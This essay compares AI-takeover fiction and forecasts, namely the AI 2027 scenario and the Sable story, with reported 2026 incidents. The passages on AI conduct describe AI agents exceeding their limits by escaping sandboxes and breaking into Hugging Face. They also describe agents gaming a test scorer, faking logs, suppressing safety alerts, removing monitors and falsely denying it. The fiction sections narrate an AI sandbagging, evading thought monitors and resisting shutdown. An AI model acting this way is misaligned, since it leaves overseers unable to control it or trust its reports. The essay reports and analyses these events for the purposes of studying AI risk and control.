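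The published dates have moved in both directions. In July 2025, changes to the model delayed its median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. In December 2025, a replacement model used a slightly easier milestone, the "automated coder". An AI company reaches it when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The second-quarter update made the forecasts slightly earlier again.

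Some readers saw the December revision as a retreat, but the forecast changed less than one news summary, The Gentle Light, made it appear. The summary reported that the authors had first named 2027 for autonomous programming and now expected it in the early 2030s, with superintelligence perhaps in 2034. This compares the most likely year in the old forecast with later, more central estimates in the new one. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder had been 2030 from the start.

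The second-quarter update also changed what the dates mean. The forecasters now estimate when each milestone will arrive if AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. This is a cleaner question, but the forecasts will be harder to check. If the date passes without an automated coder, the forecasters could fairly say that a new law or treaty had caused the delay, and nobody could test what would have happened without it. They had just described such a delay in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a story in which the American and Chinese governments put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They call the story a recommendation, not a prediction.

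### How the predictions turned out

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that the world was moving at about 65 per cent of the story's pace. The story takes 21 months to get from April 2025 to the start of 2027, when its AIs begin to transform research. At 65 per cent of the pace, this would take 32 months and end in late 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the real dates would be somewhat later, because computing power was likely to grow more slowly.

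Five of the predictions, with the authors' own findings, show where the story was right and wrong:

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| By mid-2025, AI agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | The best score was 74.5%, and 81% by the end of the year |
| In 2025, the leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| In June 2025, the leading company is worth $500 billion | OpenAI was worth this in October |
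| In late 2025, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | The lead was two months at most |
| In mid-2026, China begins to merge its AI research into one national project | The authors saw no sign of it |

*AI 2027* predicted too high a score on the programming test, as did forecasters in a survey discussed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, who expected 88 per cent by the end of 2025. The same forecasters predicted only about half of the AI companies' combined revenue, while *AI 2027* was nearly right about the leading company's revenue.

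The last two errors in the table matter most to the plot. One committee can decide the world's future only if one company is well ahead. With three companies a month or two apart, the other two could continue if OpenBrain's committee voted to stop. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) explores this in a new branch of the story, in which OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind and Agent-4 resists being shut down. The absence of a Chinese national project would make a pause easier to justify. The best Chinese models were about seven months behind in 2026, close to the six months in the story at that date. If the gap stayed that wide, the safety team could ask for several months of tests without losing the lead. In the story, a national project and the theft of Agent-2 shrink the gap to two months, which is the main argument for carrying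 on.

The speed-up of AI research, which drives the story's events after 2026, was also behind schedule. METR found in a controlled trial that experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools from early 2025, and the authors lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times faster at programming. However, people are poor judges of their own speed, and faster programming speeds up research by much less because experiments still need computing power. In the story, OpenBrain is also secure against criminal gangs and disloyal staff by mid-2026. The authors doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic had reached that level, since neither was yet secure against its own AI agents.

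The overall score depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions that Lifland and Kokotajlo measured in February concerned computing power, so they averaged by category to keep these from dominating. A simple average of all 15 would have given 75 per cent instead of about 65. In the second-quarter update they raised their estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, but they had also dropped some old predictions, including the missed programming score, which may explain part of the improvement.

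An outside check gives a similar figure. Johannes Haus, a consultant, split the scenario into 66 testable claims, and until late 2026 he put real progress at about 70 per cent of what the scenario had projected. *MIT Technology Review* cited his tracker in its own assessment that December, which Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026) summarised. The magazine found the scenario largely right about revenue, electricity use, spending on data centres, and AI's skill at hacking and programming, but badly wrong about society, the economy and regulation. Kokotajlo's group also found its largest error among these social forecasts, in how much public attention AI would get.

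The linguist Emily Bender called the scenario "Big Tech fan fiction", and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". Good predictions about revenue and electricity don't answer these criticisms. For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extended existing trends, and someone who thought the rest of the story absurd could have done the same and scored as well. People disagree about whether AIs will transform research within a year, whether training will give them goals of their own, and whether they will hide those goals. In the story, all of this happens in 2027.

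## The Sable story in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (2025)

In the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell how an AI called Sable kills everyone. They argue before the story that AIs will want things nobody chose, and after it that governments should stop anyone from building a superintelligence. They predict only the story's ending, so they have much less to grade than there is in *AI 2027*. When critics dismissed that scenario as fiction, its authors could answer by grading their predictions.

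Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the book's website, in *Resources for Part II*, that each step of a plot may look plausible even when the whole plot is very unlikely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of going as written, the chance that all ten do is about 11 per cent. But they think the outcome is more predictable than the path, because many other paths lead to it.

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they included a story because some people feel the danger more when they picture a particular way it could happen. They think ten or a hundred stories would have been more convincing, but the book had no room for them, so they told one. They set it in the near future because a later date would have meant inventing more technology. They also left out the strange accidents that fill real history, because readers would not believe them, and so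 call the story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". Both say their case has to rest on the arguments in the first part of the book, and Yudkowsky has written an essay against treating fiction as evidence.

### One night at Galvanic

Galvanic, an invented AI company, has just trained Sable, which reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words, as Agent-3 does in *AI 2027*. Sable has a lasting memory, and it thinks better the more machines it runs on, which its makers call a parallel scaling law. Galvanic tests it by running it for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI, to work on a set of mathematical problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved when the book came out. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the video channel AI in Context, which retold the story, quotes the book's estimate that a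 person would need fourteen thousand years to think all of Sable's steps of thought if each were worth one English word.

Sable spends only part of the night on mathematics. It uses the rest to gain knowledge and improve its ways of thinking, according to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nobody told it to do this, but training had rewarded it for learning more and wasting nothing. In *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* Yudkowsky and Soares describe such habits as the seeds of preferences that nobody intended.

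After an hour, Sable's thinking has changed so much that Galvanic's alarms no longer work. The company had tested them on earlier models, and they detect thoughts about escape only in the form those models used. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the change to people switching from talk of gods throwing lightning to talk of electrical discharges, which a guard listening for the word "Zeus" would miss.

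Sable now sees that it could do more with fewer restrictions. It has no internet connection, but it knows that Galvanic will train it further on whatever thinking led to good answers. It therefore mixes its own plans into that thinking. It solves a few modest problems but holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which would attract too much attention. The next morning the engineers unknowingly reinforce its plans, and days later they release Sable to corporate customers.

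Galvanic is a fairly careful company. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* that readers might otherwise think Sable won only because the authors were cynical about AI companies. They expect the most reckless company to be much less careful than Galvanic, and that company is the one that matters in a race, because if three companies hold back and a fourth does not, the fourth builds the superintelligence. Still, the story covers only the precautions that Yudkowsky and Soares gave Galvanic. A company that first ran Sable on a hundredth of the machines might have noticed the change in Sable's thinking while the AI could do little with it.

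### Money, friends and a substitute

The copies of Sable on customers' networks begin to work together. They get the model itself out of Galvanic and obtain 2,000 GPUs by theft, fraud or blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways each step could have worked but do not say which one did. From then on, a copy that nobody monitors directs the others.

Sable can't simply make itself smarter, because more training might change its goals and it isn't yet clever enough to redesign itself without changing them. It has the same alignment problem as its makers and is more cautious about it than they were. Instead, it breaks into Galvanic and replaces the company's next public model, Sable-mini, with one of its own design, which puts Sable in contact with the public.

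For two months, copies of Sable-mini befriend lonely people, swindle others and take remote jobs, using generated video for the interviews. They influence lobbyists and supply criminals with software, and a human helper keeps robots for Sable in a remote barn. After three more months, Sable's main worry is rival AIs. It spoils other companies' training runs and turns their researchers against them, but it can't reach some military laboratories whose networks aren't connected to the internet. Like ELOPe in *Avogadro Corp*, Sable would need to do most of this whatever its ultimate goal was.

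### The plague and the handover

Killing everyone at this stage would destroy Sable too, because people still run the power stations and repair the data centres. It needs them alive but dependent. A narrower, obedient version of Sable designs a contagious disease that starts like a mild cold and later causes cancer. The police arrest a researcher who had been following an AI's suggestion. Each patient needs a personal treatment, which Sable-mini can work out in an hour, so people devote every GPU in the world to running it. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead and nobody resists automation anymore. Then the cancers return, and humanoid robots take over the jobs of the dead.

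In *Colossus*, people obey a machine because it will fire a missile if they refuse. Sable's victims also face death if they refuse, but they believe they are accepting help. They could still switch off Sable-mini, though they would lose the only treatment they have.

Three years after the night at Galvanic, Sable understands its own mind well enough to improve it while keeping its goals. It becomes a superintelligence and no longer needs people. It builds microscopic factories that copy themselves, and so many fusion reactors that waste heat limits its growth. It lets the oceans boil to carry the heat away. Yudkowsky and Soares think Sable would probably kill the remaining people on purpose, but that those people might also die as a side effect. Its probes then take over other stars. Distant aliens who solved their own alignment problem find their expansion blocked by galaxies Sable has already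 claimed.

*Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* concedes that the particular machines are guesses, but expresses more confidence that a superintelligence would come close to the limits of physics, whatever it built. The argument depends little on either claim, because people in the story lose control long before the oceans boil.

### What the chess analogy needs

After the story, Yudkowsky and Soares compare Sable with Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. You can't predict Stockfish's moves, because if you could, you would play as well as it does. But "that you will lose is, ultimately, an easy call". This is right about chess, where the rules and a long record of games settle several things that an argument about AI still has to establish.

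In chess one side's win is the other side's loss, but an AI and humanity are opponents only if human survival or control gets in the way of something the AI wants. Williams (2026), in *Book review*, was not convinced that this conflict is inevitable. He asked why a superintelligence should share the drive to maximise consumption that he associated with American capitalism. The usual answer is that an AI would seek resources as an instrumental goal, a means to its other aims, but how much it would take depends on those aims. An AI that one data centre could satisfy would have less reason to take the whole planet, though it might still want to prevent anyone from switching the data centre off.

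The chess analogy assumes that both sides start with equal pieces. Anyone who plays a little could beat Stockfish if it had only its king. Sable starts in roughly that position, with no money, no body and no internet connection, while people own every chip it runs on. Most of the plot is about how Sable gets what it lacks, and the analogy can't show that it would succeed.

Nobody has seen a superintelligence compete with humanity, either. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make the same case in non-fiction form in *The Problem*. They point out that in a year, AI went from never beating the worst professional players of the board game Go to never losing to the best. That is good evidence that machines don't stop at the human level. But Go, like chess, has no hidden information, and a program can play millions of practice games against itself. An AI can't practise taking over the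 world, and it would have to act on guesses about people and wait for experiments and deliveries. According to the Lawfare review, whether a misaligned AI would succeed is one of the questions the book leaves open.

A person losing at chess can't call for help or stop the game. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who defends the story in his *Book Review*, says it depends on several "hard steps": Sable's copies have to cooperate, Sable has to get well ahead of other AIs, and nobody can discover Sable in a way that leads to a coordinated response. Cooperation is now the easiest of these to believe. A year after the book's publication, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) described swarms of agents at OpenAI that had worked together to cheat on tasks and get internet access.

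The lead over other AIs is harder to judge. *AI 2027* found a gap of at most two months between the leading companies in late 2025. Two months would be plenty for an AI that becomes dangerous overnight, as Sable does, but very little for one that takes a year. As for discovery, Mowshowitz expects that many people would suspect something but that their suspicion would make little difference. He recalls that companies kept adding lead to petrol for a long time despite clear warning signs.

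These steps limit how much a large choice of routes can prove. Suppose Sable has twenty independent ways to get money, each with a 15 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 96 per cent, so we can safely predict that Sable gets money without knowing how. But every route to the ending also passes through the three hard steps. If each has a 70 per cent chance, the chance of the ending drops to about 33 per cent, and adding more ways to get money cannot raise it above 35 per cent. A one-in-three chance of extinction would be an excellent reason to stop, but it would not make extinction an easy call. For that, Yudkowsky and Soares need to argue that each of the three steps has a close to 100 per cent chance.

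*If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* also doubts that closing off routes would help. It argues that a superintelligence kept out of laboratories and computer networks would find another way, perhaps by founding a religion, and that the time to stop it is before anyone creates it. This is convincing for the superintelligence at the end of the story, but Sable spends three years as something less than that. If better security during those years cut each of those twenty chances to 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success would fall to about 18 per cent.

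### Too many twists

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, recommends the book in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* but calls the Sable story "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". He likes *AI 2027* partly because it is boring. Its AI goes wrong gradually during testing, the company releases it for the usual reasons, and people hand over the economy because that makes economic sense. The Sable story needs a secret plan, stolen money and a plague, and readers may stop believing it at any of these twists.

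His main complaint is about the parallel scaling law, which takes Sable from safe to dangerous in one night. If Yudkowsky and Soares think such a jump is likely, he argues, that belief is their real disagreement with more moderate researchers, and they should have defended it. If they don't, he can't see why the jump is in the story except to rig it.

Mowshowitz answered that few of the details matter to the result, and that Google DeepMind had released a parallel technique, Deep Think, after Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story. AI in Context's 40-minute video gives a better answer by leaving out the scaling law, which the plot evidently doesn't need. In the video, Sable runs as many separate copies, reasons in words and retrains itself, much as a larger version of today's models might. But Alexander's question remains, since any version has to explain why the company doesn't get the months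 of warning signs that OpenBrain gets in *AI 2027*.

Alexander suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are still arguing with critics from 2005, who insisted that nobody would be foolish enough to put an AI in charge of anything. He thinks companies will do it. Mowshowitz agrees about the companies, but says that many newcomers still raise the objection, so the story has to answer it. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself, which would have taken the plot straight to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares chose a slower course because a quick one would have felt less plausible. Alexander also wanted a plausible story, but for readers who already expect companies to be careless.

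Other reviewers disagreed about whether the story explains anything. SuperSummary valued it for presenting obscure training methods as a recognisable chain of cause and effect. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* found the book's argument urgent but "not well developed", and noted drily that the AI targets AI researchers first.

### A believable enemy or an accurate one

*I Read Red Heart and I Heart It* praises *Red Heart* for leaving out bioweapons and mind control, which Lunt lists along with boiling oceans as things that put ordinary readers off. The Sable story includes both boiling oceans and a bioweapon. It has less mind control than one might expect, because Sable mostly uses bribes, blackmail and friendship, which people already use on one another.

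Lunt's only evidence about readers was a personal impression. Williams, who was reading widely about AI for a general audience, objected to the authors' certainty and to the idea that a superintelligence must want the Earth for itself. He did not complain about the plague or the oceans. He is only one reader, but removing every exotic weapon from the plot would not address his objections.

Lunt also liked the AI in *Red Heart* because it seemed like a difficult enemy that the hero could in theory beat, whereas the AIs in *AI 2027* were more like gods. A commenter replied that real superintelligence will be more like a god, and that people could beat it only in the sense that the commenter could beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, or that Cuba could conquer the United States. Lunt answered, "I probably agree," so the two differed mainly over what readers will accept.

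The commenter's comparisons do not both fit an AI that has only just escaped. It may have Carlsen's advantage in skill, but it is the weaker side in resources, as Cuba is. Sable is beatable for much of the story, when it fears rival AIs and would not survive a long power cut. An accurate story can therefore have a beatable enemy if people have to beat it early, which is awkward for a thriller because the fight usually comes at the end.

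Another problem is that if Sable can always find a different way to win, no hole in the plot counts against the story. Readers then can't tell whether Yudkowsky and Soares have shown that Sable would win or have just decided that it does. They invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well, and they expect the AI in it to be unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. This is a good exercise, and *AI 2027* partly supports their prediction, since it acknowledges that its slower ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions. But an implausible happy story is weak evidence about the chance of a happy outcome, because Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that any story that detailed is unlikely to come true.

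## How the plots compare with what AI systems have done

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated computers and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. More incidents came to light over the following months, and companies, lawmakers and a state government responded. Readers who wonder whether *Colossus* or the Sable story is realistic can now compare it with a short record of what AI systems have done. Before these incidents, they mostly had other stories and forecasts.

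### The five plots side by side

| | *Colossus* | *Avogadro Corp* | *Red Heart* | *AI 2027* | The Sable story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal given | Keep the country safe from attack | Defend and advance the ELOPe project | Let the person in charge correct it | Succeed at hard research tasks | Solve mathematical problems |
| First unnoticed step | Talks to Guardian too fast for anyone to follow | Alters staff email to get servers | None by the AI, though a spy hides his purpose from its builders | Does some alignment research badly on purpose | Mixes its own plans into thinking that training will reinforce |
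| Resources gained | Both superpowers' missiles, and surveillance | Servers, money, contractors, armed barges | The trust of the people around it | The trust of officials, then factories | Stolen chips, money, human helpers, robots |
| Part played by the race | Both sides build in secret, and the USNA seals its machine | None, apart from a dispute over servers | Gives the builders a reason to cut tests short | A rival two months behind is the case for carrying on | Sable fears rival AIs and sabotages them |
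| Shutdown attempt | Leaders cut the link, and plotters later disable warheads | The company tries to remove it, and the fight escalates to bombs | The CIA may want its spy to sabotage the AI | A committee votes six to four, one way in each ending | People could switch off Sable-mini, but would lose their only treatment |
| Ending | The machine rules | The program survives in secret and people prosper | Neither utopia nor extinction | Extinction, or a settled solar system | Extinction |

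Four of the goals in these stories are jobs that a government or an employer might assign, and Yunna's goal in *Red Heart* is meant to avoid the trouble that such jobs lead to. No one asks a machine to take over the world. The first hidden step usually looks like ordinary work too. For example, Avogadro's managers read their email, and Galvanic's engineers train Sable on whatever led to good answers.

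The race matters less consistently. *Avogadro Corp* has no race, and ELOPe still escapes control. In *AI 2027*, the committee would have little reason to keep using Agent-4 if no rival were close behind.

The endings seem to depend mostly on whether people try to stop the machine before or after it has a way to resist. Colossus commands the missiles before anyone cuts its link to Guardian, and ELOPe has servers all over the world by the end of its fight with the company, and both survive. In the slower ending of *AI 2027*, the committee acts while Agent-4 still depends on its maker's computers, and people keep control. Five invented plots can't prove a rule about the world, since their writers chose the outcomes, but they are a reason to ask, about any real incident, what the AI controlled when somebody tried to stop it.

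### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no contact with the others. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the trouble came from a research model the company never meant to release.

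*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had turned a shared store of software into a message board. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve as set. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, reports that agents found a way to cheat and produce the answer to any task within four hours. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had got the answer.

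So the agents tried to find out how the scorer worked to fool it, which was their main reason for attacking Hugging Face. They already had the answers and didn't need to steal them. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check they were guarding against, so they could have passed by submitting their answers on the first evening, and the several days of hacking did not raise their scores.

ELOPe is the closest match among the five. An OpenAI agent trying to pass a test thought it needed to know how the scorer worked, so it wanted files on someone else's servers. Nobody had asked it to study the scorer or get the files, just as nobody asked ELOPe for armed barges. The two are less alike in how they treat people. ELOPe gets nearly everything by manipulating them, while Greenblatt writes that the OpenAI agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. The agents did fake parts of their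 own logs in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined, but these were small trials, easy to spot, and meant for an automatic scorer.

The message board also has a precedent in *Colossus*, where two separately built machines, Colossus and Guardian, find each other and start to cooperate. When people cut the link between them, the machines launch missiles to get it back. In early July, heavy use by the agents knocked out OpenAI's software store. Security staff rebuilt the store, which wiped the message board, although the leaders of that response didn't know the board existed. Testing resumed, and by 8 July agents had made a new board, which only required finding another way to leave notes.

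The Sable story begins much like the real case, with a company testing a new AI on hard problems overnight and the AI using the time for something else. But Sable is patient and discreet, while the real agents overloaded the service they depended on. Their actions were also aimed at the test itself, whereas Sable starts planning for the years after it.

By the time OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, agents had administrator access to a group of the company's own research computers and had collected passwords and keys from Hugging Face's servers in four regions. That is much more access than Agent-4 has when the committee votes. However, although the agents had broken into many computers, they still ran only as part of OpenAI's tests, which OpenAI could end.

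This conclusion depends heavily on OpenAI's own account. METR's team of three spent six days at the company and could study only the period from 7 to 13 July, so it could not examine the agents' later access to OpenAI's own computers, the part of the incident most like a takeover plot. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without an explicit note. The investigators posted their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, on LessWrong, where one commenter objected to calling such a report independent. Another was alarmed that the team had to use AI to read the transcripts, and mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. METR acknowledges that the AI tools it used were often unreliable.

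### A crowd without a mastermind

In each of the five stories, the danger has a name and, more or less, a single mind. That is easier to write and read about than the 1,200 agents in the July incident, which had different tasks, argued, divided up the work and got in each other's way. One agent complained on the board that another had blocked its queue and ignored requests to pause. A few agents had more influence than the rest. METR estimates that one sent about a tenth of all the assignments, and agents that took its assignments often passed parts of them on.

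Some agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that looked at the board, called the attack "clearly unethical" and left. Others vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner under false pretences, or something close to it. The Sable story has no real counterpart to these refusals, since every copy works for the same end. The refusals also fall short of Yunna's standard in *Red Heart*, because an agent that wanted people to stay in charge would also tell someone what the others were doing.

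Unlike a mastermind, a crowd of agents can be dangerous even if most of them are neither clever nor badly behaved to begin with. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tests. If each of 10,000 agents, searching on its own, had one chance in a thousand of finding a way to contact the others, the chance that none of them found it would be about one in 22,000. Once one agent has found a way and left a note, the rest only need to read it and go along with it.

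It took little for an agent to go along with others. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's computers was unauthorised and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. An engineer who had asked only about the first agent's goals a few minutes before it joined the attack would have got a reassuring answer.

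In July, agents also recruited "sacrificial" colleagues, who ended their own runs early and risked failing their tasks so that the others could learn about the scorer. Most of the plots would not lead a reader to expect this. ELOPe and Sable, for example, both work hard to stay running. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists this behavior among the things she got wrong before she joined METR's investigation. It counts against the idea that a capable agent will always protect itself, but not against instrumental goals in general, because an agent that cares about what the group achieves has little reason to protect one run out of a thousand.

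The best fictional match may therefore be outside these five books. A commenter on METR's report pointed to "The Terrarium", a LessWrong story in which agents use emotional language to pressure others into sacrificing themselves, especially those with little of their budget left. The commenter also noticed that the story is full of dread, while the investigators mostly remembered excitement, though they had not studied the agents' language systematically. Čapek's robots in *R.U.R.* also act as a group, but they know they are in a revolt.

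### A small motive

AI agents broke into another company's systems to find out how a test was marked. A novelist would be unlikely to choose this as the cause of a catastrophe. The motive can seem reassuring, because a system whose goal is a good mark has no larger goal and no reason to continue once the test ends.

This is only partly reassuring. Hertling's plot already suggests that an AI can get out of control without a grand ambition, since ELOPe wants only to keep its project going. In July, agents with a small aim got into dozens of servers that belonged to someone else. Their aims also grew, as some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access because these might be useful to the group. One noted, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". This is probably the clearest example in the record of agents coming to pursue a means for its own sake, which is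 roughly how Yudkowsky and Soares say Sable's preferences begin.

One reader of Cotra's essay suggested that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description. The system may just have been trying very hard to finish its task, and found that talking to others, hiding information and influencing the evaluator all helped. That explanation fits both the July incident and *Avogadro Corp*. It distinguishes the incident from stories in which a machine comes to want power for its own sake, such as the film of *Colossus* on one reading, but much less from stories about instrumental goals.

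The tests were partly to blame. An agent that has an impossible task and no permitted way to give up can't succeed honestly, so any trick looks better than stopping. OpenAI has since begun training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. It had also run these tests without the protections its customers get, and it found that those protections made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during ExploitGym. Galvanic is more careful than OpenAI was in these tests, but it still loses control of Sable.

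### Agents that weakened their own monitors

*OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes two incidents in October that happened during ordinary engineering work inside OpenAI. Neither involved a hacking test or an impossible task.

On 3 October, an agent running on the model GPT-6.1 Sol was collecting staff feedback from the workplace chat program Slack. A researcher had told it not to post anything there. When the job's safety monitor stalled, the agent decided that the ban on posting didn't cover safety alerts. A helper agent agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then reversed that decision and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording problems but no longer alerted any human. In its report to the researcher, the first agent mentioned only that it had sent no messages.

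Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was copying part of one program into another. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When it passed the job to a helper, it softened that instruction to monitoring "as appropriate", and it and the helper then took the softer wording as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a check that monitoring was on with a check that it was off. When the user asked whether the agent had removed the monitor, it said no.

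In the Slack case, an agent decided what counted as a message. Similarly, the machine in *Colossus* may act only when there is a threat, but it decides for itself what a threat is. The Astra case is less familiar from fiction. Williamson's humanoids and Jones's computer keep their instructions exactly as given and carry them out in terrible ways, whereas Astra's instruction grew weaker as one agent passed it to another. The false denial does have a parallel in *AI 2027*, where Agent-3 covers up failed experiments.

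Sable escapes its alarms and then uses its freedom, but neither October agent is known to have used the lack of oversight for anything except finishing its job. Neither case received OpenAI's highest severity rating, which is only partly reassuring because neither run stopped automatically and OpenAI had seen several other cases in which an agent launched software with the monitoring switched off.

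OpenAI has said publicly that it doesn't yet have "a satisfying explanation" for why its agents disabled their own monitoring, a statement quoted in The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The behaviour could be what the company calls "benign" over-persistence, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported, or the models could have a particular tendency to avoid being watched.

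Readers of *Colossus* face a similar puzzle after the machine destroys Los Angeles, but they have only the text to go on. OpenAI can experiment, and plans to run paired tests, restart agents many times from the same point and examine the models' internal activity. A paired test might give agents the same copying job twice, once with a safety monitor in the way and once with an equally obstructive tool unrelated to safety. Carelessness is the likelier explanation if agents remove each tool in about 2 per cent of runs, but not if they remove the unrelated tool in 2 per cent and the monitor in 10. The result would matter because clearer instructions could fix carelessness but might only teach an evasive model what to avoid saying.

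### Pauses and a faster switch

In *AI 2027*, one committee decides the fate of the world in one month. OpenAI instead made a series of smaller decisions. In August it paused some training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said the pause covered reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run would stay on hold for longer. In an interview quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, chief executive Sam Altman said it was "a good time to slow down".

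Monitors then caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the pause and adds that the company had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet safety standards. EconoTimes summarised the post in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The first monitoring incident took place two days after the pause ended, although nothing published connects the two.

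The pauses resemble the slower ending of *AI 2027*, in which a company also stops after seeing warning signs from an unreleased model. Unlike in the story, stopping didn't settle the matter. OpenAI started again within weeks, and it will probably have to make the same decision many more times. Repeated decisions give people chances to correct a mistake, which the characters in *AI 2027* don't expect to get, but they also mean that one good decision won't be enough.

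The company has also built a central off switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks the work of models across the company's research computers and can halt their output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. Model output also stops if Control Room breaks down. This design is the opposite of the sealed one in *Colossus*.

Thirty-five seconds is fast, but most of the delay in July came before the shutdown. An internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, about seven weeks before the security alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. Under rules that OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got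 into Hugging Face. If so, better monitoring would have saved more than a week, while the faster switch saves minutes. The October incidents complicate this comparison because agents interfered with the monitoring. A switch also reaches only the computers connected to it, so it would have been little use against ELOPe in the novel's last chapters.

The pauses fit the race less well, because by the simple logic of these plots no company stops while its rivals continue. Yet in November, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and it said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called the delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead.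 White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers had already backed Amodei's call for a slower pace in September.

Competition between AI companies did not make pausing impossible, so the plots that assume it does look too rigid. They may still be right about longer pauses. A company can pause for six weeks and hope to catch up, particularly if its rivals are slowing down too. As of 2026, no company had deliberately given up its lead by pausing for longer, which is the choice the committee in *AI 2027* believes it faces.

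### Courts and lawmakers

In the five plots, governments mostly own the AI, obey it or respond too late. Real governments were slower and less united, and more of them got involved. EconoTimes reported that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments, and asked a court to order safeguards. In Washington, lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill by August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Rep. Lieu's website. President Trump urged the industry to police itself.

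None of the five plots depends on a lawsuit, since a court hearing would be an anticlimax after a long build-up to superintelligence. But the omission affects what readers expect. A court order works while a company still controls its machines, before anything irreversible has happened, and the novels tend to hurry through that period.

The plots also differ from reality in the number of incidents. In each story, a single AI's escape sets off everything that follows. In 2026 there were dozens of escapes at OpenAI alone, and other companies had their own. Meta disclosed in August that a model in development had hacked an outside system after an independent testing firm set up its test incorrectly. People who see dozens of small failures get much more warning than Galvanic does, but they can also get used to the failures.

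### Has reality caught up with the fiction?

Some people who followed these events closely think the loss of control described in these stories has happened, or nearly has. In September the *Guardian* published an essay by Garrison Lovely, who wrote *Obsolete*, with a headline that began "We have started losing control of AI". A LessWrong moderator who recommended METR's report wrote that people had predicted the outline of all this long ago, but was still shaken to see it happen.

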